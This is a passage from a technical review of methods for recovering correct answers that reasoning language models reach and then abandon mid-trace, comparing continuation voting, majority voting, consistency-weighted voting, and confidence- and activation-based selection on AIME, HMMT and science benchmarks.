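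Hammoud and colleagues, whose continuation answers the first section described, choose by a vote:

1. The model writes one complete trace, always choosing its most probable next word.
2. A program splits the trace wherever a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" marks a change of direction.
3. From the end of each part, the model continues reasoning until it gives an answer. It sees the question and the trace up to that point.
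4. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extracts the answer from each continuation, and the most frequent answer wins. In a tie, the answer that appeared earliest wins.

Suppose nine people meet and every pair shakes hands once, except one married couple. The correct number of handshakes is 35. The table shows an invented trace in four parts.

| Part of the trace | Answer when the model continues from the end of this part |
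|---|---|
| There are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, less one for the couple, so 35. | 35 |
| Wait, two people shake 7 hands and seven people shake 8. That makes 70, and half of 70 is 35. | 35 |
| Hmm, a couple is two people, so I should take away two handshakes. | 35 |
| Alternatively, 36 − 2 = 34. The answer is 34. | 34 |

The trace ends at 34, but three of the four continuations give 35, so the vote returns the right answer. In the third continuation, the model identifies its mistake before reaching an answer.

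Voting recovers an abandoned answer only if the model would usually have kept it. Voting would probably fail on the first section's invented trace, where most continuations from the third sentence gave the wrong answer, 28. It works best on the traces Du and colleagues describe, in which the success rate reaches a high level but ends low. Even on those traces, the success rate has to stay high across several cuts, because each cut supplies only one vote.

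### Gains on 30 problems

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They compared the most frequent answer with the original trace's final answer, using both greedy continuations, which always take the most probable next word, and sampled ones.

Light-R1-7B gained the most on AIME 2024, at 13.3 percentage points with sampled continuations. Three other models gained 10 points. On AIME 2025, the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B gained the most, at 10 points each. Some combinations of model and question set showed no gain. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for DeepScaleR on AIME 2024 and by 3.3 points for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025.

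Each set has 30 problems, so 13.3 points is four problems and 10 points is three. Even if the vote corrected four answers and spoiled none, all four changes would go the same way by chance one time in eight if each were equally likely to help or hurt. The 13.3-point gain is also the best of 28 results. The general direction of the results is more persuasive than any single figure, although all 28 come from the same 60 problems.

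Hammoud and colleagues write that they never saw the vote replace a right final answer with a wrong one. This can't be true of all their results, because the vote lowered accuracy in some of them, which requires at least one such replacement. They may have meant only the problems whose answers they plotted.

The length limit is a more serious problem. Hammoud and colleagues limited each model call to 8,192 new tokens. The original trace had to finish within that limit, but a continuation that started 7,000 tokens into it could bring the total to more than 15,000. Many AIME traces need more than 8,192 tokens. In Huang and colleagues' training experiments, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 12,540 tokens on AIME 2025.

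When a response contained no answer in the expected format, the extracting model picked the number most likely to be the answer. A trace cut off at the length limit could therefore be marked wrong even though the reasoning model had not given a final answer. If a continuation then finished the calculation correctly, the method would gain a point without recovering an abandoned answer. Hammoud and colleagues don't report how many traces reached the limit.

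The greedy results add to this suspicion. A model that always chooses the most probable next word should, in principle, write the same continuation whenever it is given the same text. Greedy continuations should therefore reproduce the original trace and its answer, and voting over them should change nothing. Yet the distilled 14-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on AIME 2025 with greedy continuations. Small differences in the prompt or in numerical rounding could have changed what the model wrote, but some of these continuations may be the original trace with more room to finish.

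### The same computation spent on separate traces

Continuation voting also uses far more computation than the single trace Hammoud and colleagues compare it with. If a 10,000-token trace is split into 20 equal parts and each continuation is as long as the text that originally followed the cut, the continuations add 95,000 tokens. The same computation could generate nine or ten new traces.

The usual way to use extra computation is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model solves the problem several times from the start and we take the most frequent final answer. There is reason to expect this to work at least as well as sampling new endings from the middle of a trace. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its traces, and we cut those traces partway through and sample new endings, about 60% of the new endings should also be right, because the same model is continuing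 the same text. A single continuation is therefore no better on average than the original ending, so any gain has to come from combining several continuations. But continuations of one trace share its opening, including any mistakes in it, whereas separate traces can make different mistakes.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) made the fair comparison between continuation voting and majority voting by giving both the same number of tokens per problem. They wrote their own version of continuation voting and tested GPT-OSS-20B on questions from AIME 2025, the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 science problems.

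| Questions | Method | 250,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Majority voting | 48.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Continuation voting | 46.4% | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| HMMT | Majority voting | 73.6% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| HMMT | Continuation voting | 73.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Majority voting | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
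| AIME 2025 | Continuation voting | 86.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

Continuation voting did worse in eight of the nine comparisons, and its only lead, of 0.3 points, was within the margin of error. Unfinished traces can't have affected this test much, since only 0.03% of GPT-OSS-20B's initial responses on AIME 2025 lacked a readable answer.

The test covers one model. It also doesn't measure how well the method chooses within a single trace, because Iwase and colleagues pooled continuations from several traces. It does show that someone with spare computation would do at least as well by starting new traces.

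### Varied answers as a warning

Intermediate answers may be more useful for detecting a wrong answer than for replacing it. Hammoud and colleagues measured how much the continuations from one trace disagreed, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that gave answer a. If all continuations agree, H is 0. In the handshake example, where three continuations answered 35 and one answered 34, H is 0.81. Four different answers would give an H of 2. Average entropy was higher on the problems a model got wrong than on those it got right.

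Difficulty alone could produce this pattern, because hard problems lead to both varied answers and wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question. They cut each trace three-quarters of the way through, had the model continue once, and checked whether it gave the same answer. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B repeated 88% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones. On the science problems, the figures were 55% and 14%. Models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

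Some of this gap would exist even if a model could not tell right answers from wrong ones, because a question has one right answer to return to but often many wrong ones. The signal is still useful in practice. Its AUC within a question ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was higher than those of five confidence measures in 15 of the 20 combinations.

Iwase and colleagues weight a majority vote by whether each trace and its continuation agree. In one version, an answer gets a full vote if both give it and a quarter of a vote if only one does. Suppose three traces end in 28 and their continuations give 30, 32 and 24, while two other traces end in 24 and their continuations repeat it. Ordinary voting returns 28 by three votes to two. Weighted voting returns 24, which gets 2.25 votes (two full votes and a quarter), while 28 gets 0.75 (three quarter-votes).

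They also prove when this helps in a simplified case with only two possible answers, as the number of traces grows without limit. Ordinary voting then settles on the right answer only if the model gives it more than half the time. If r_C is the chance that a right answer is repeated and r_W the chance that a wrong one is, weighted voting needs a success rate above only

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With GPT-OSS-20B's average rates on AIME 2025, that is 0.43 / (0.88 + 0.43), or about 33%.

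At 1 million tokens, replacing ordinary voting with this version of weighted voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.2% on the science problems, from 77.5% to 80.0% on HMMT, and from 89.6% to 90.1% on AIME 2025. It did not help where wrong answers were nearly as repeatable as right ones, as with Nemotron2-9B on the science problems.

*Learning When to Sample* (2026) tracks the probability of each answer option after every sentence of one trace. It uses the changes in these probabilities to estimate whether the answer is wrong, and generates more traces only when the answer is probably wrong.

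### Confidence and activations

Most answer-selection methods choose among separate traces. They score each trace as a whole and compare final answers, so a correct answer that the model abandoned in one trace can be selected only if another trace ends with it.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) weights each trace's vote by the model's confidence and can leave out the least confident traces. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scores how confidence changes over a trace, then adds up the scores of the traces that end in the same answer.

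Confidence is often a poor guide to correctness on hard problems. Iwase and colleagues tested how well several of these measures separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and many did little better than chance on the harder combinations. For Ministral3-14B, confidence near the end of the trace had an AUC between 0.35 and 0.42, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Keeping only the most confident tenth of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the science problems lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 42.5% at 1 million tokens.

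Activations may work better than confidence for choosing an answer. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a scorer to rate reasoning steps from their activations and tested it on 256 traces per question from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The scorer ranked correct traces above incorrect ones for the same question more reliably than confidence did, even early in the trace.

Vilas and colleagues used their three measures of change in the activations in a similar way. The model generated up to five traces, one at a time, and they accepted the first whose measure passed a threshold. If none passed, they took a majority vote over the five. Compared with always voting over five traces, this used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

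The average accuracy gain varies by benchmark, from about 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond to 1.6 on route-finding and 5.6 on AIME 2025, the smallest set. In the best single result, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 84.1%, but choosing the shortest of the five traces raised it to 80.0%. Since all three measures partly depend on length, some of that gain may come from favouring short traces. Length can't explain all the gains, because choosing the shortest trace lowered the other two models' accuracy on AIME 2025, while the activation measures mostly raised it.

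*Sample More, Reflect Less* tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that asking a model to judge its own candidate answers works worse than choosing the most common one.

In all four settings that *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports, accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower when the model chose among its own candidate answers than when the most frequent answer was used. The candidates came from separate attempts rather than a single trace, but the result makes it less likely that a small model could pick out the answer it should have kept from its own trace.

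### Choosing within one trace

Few methods choose among the intermediate answers of a single trace. The closest is TRACE, from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026). After each step, TRACE obtains a candidate answer and measures the model's confidence in it. It scores the candidates from the last few steps by confidence and how consistently they recur, and stops when the best score passes a threshold. TRACE can therefore return an answer other than the latest, but not one that the model dropped long before.

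*ReHoPER* (2026) has a model work through a series of intermediate questions along several paths and make a prediction after each question. All the predictions count in the final vote. Counting them all was more robust than using only the latest prediction from each path. But the vote combines different paths as well as different steps, so the benefit doesn't come only from looking back within a trace.

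### Why oracle stopping does so much better

Oracle stopping would add 22.1 points to Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA and 33.3 points on AIME 2025, according to Caldarella and colleagues' figures. Practical methods have produced much smaller gains, although none of these studies applied a practical method and oracle stopping to the same traces.

A practical method can make two kinds of mistake that an oracle can't. Let q be the share of abandoned right answers that the method recovers, and b the share of right final answers that it replaces with wrong ones. Then

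accuracy after choosing = final accuracy + q × abandonment rate − b × final accuracy

Oracle stopping recovers every abandoned answer (q = 1) and spoils no right ones (b = 0). Qwen3's final accuracy on GPQA is 55.8%, so a method that spoiled a tenth of its right answers would lose 5.6 points and would have to recover a quarter of the abandoned ones to break even. On easier mathematics, a method can spoil a smaller share of right answers before accuracy falls. For a small model that is right on 80% of problems and abandons a right answer on 3.4%, spoiling more than about 4% of the right answers would lower accuracy even if the method recovered every abandoned one.

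Abandoned answers are hard to recover because the right answer may appear on only a few lines of a trace. An oracle needs it to appear only once. If the forced answer is right on five lines and the same wrong answer appears on 80, the oracle counts the trace as correct, but a vote over the forced answers returns the wrong one. Weighting the votes by confidence won't change the result if the model is just as confident in the wrong answer.

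Also, no method can reliably recover a correct answer that was a lucky guess, because nothing in the trace distinguishes it from the wrong guesses around it. If half of the correct answers Qwen3 abandoned on GPQA were lucky guesses, a method that used the evidence perfectly could reliably recover only about 11 of the 22 points.

Cutting and continuing traces also produces few right answers that new traces would miss. Iwase and colleagues calculated how well an ideal selector would do if it picked the right answer whenever any trace ended with it. Adding the answers from continuations hardly changed the result when the total number of tokens was the same.

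Majority voting recovers many abandoned answers using only the final answers of traces. If a model abandons the right answer in one trace out of ten, most of its other traces will end with that answer. Choosing from the middle of a trace would matter most where the model repeatedly reaches the right answer but usually drops it, as Zhou and colleagues' small model did on five problems. On such problems, majority voting would tend to return a wrong answer, and so would continuation voting if most continuations repeated the mistake. A method that used the forced answers directly could still find the right one, but it would need a way to rank that answer above the wrong one the model usually gives.
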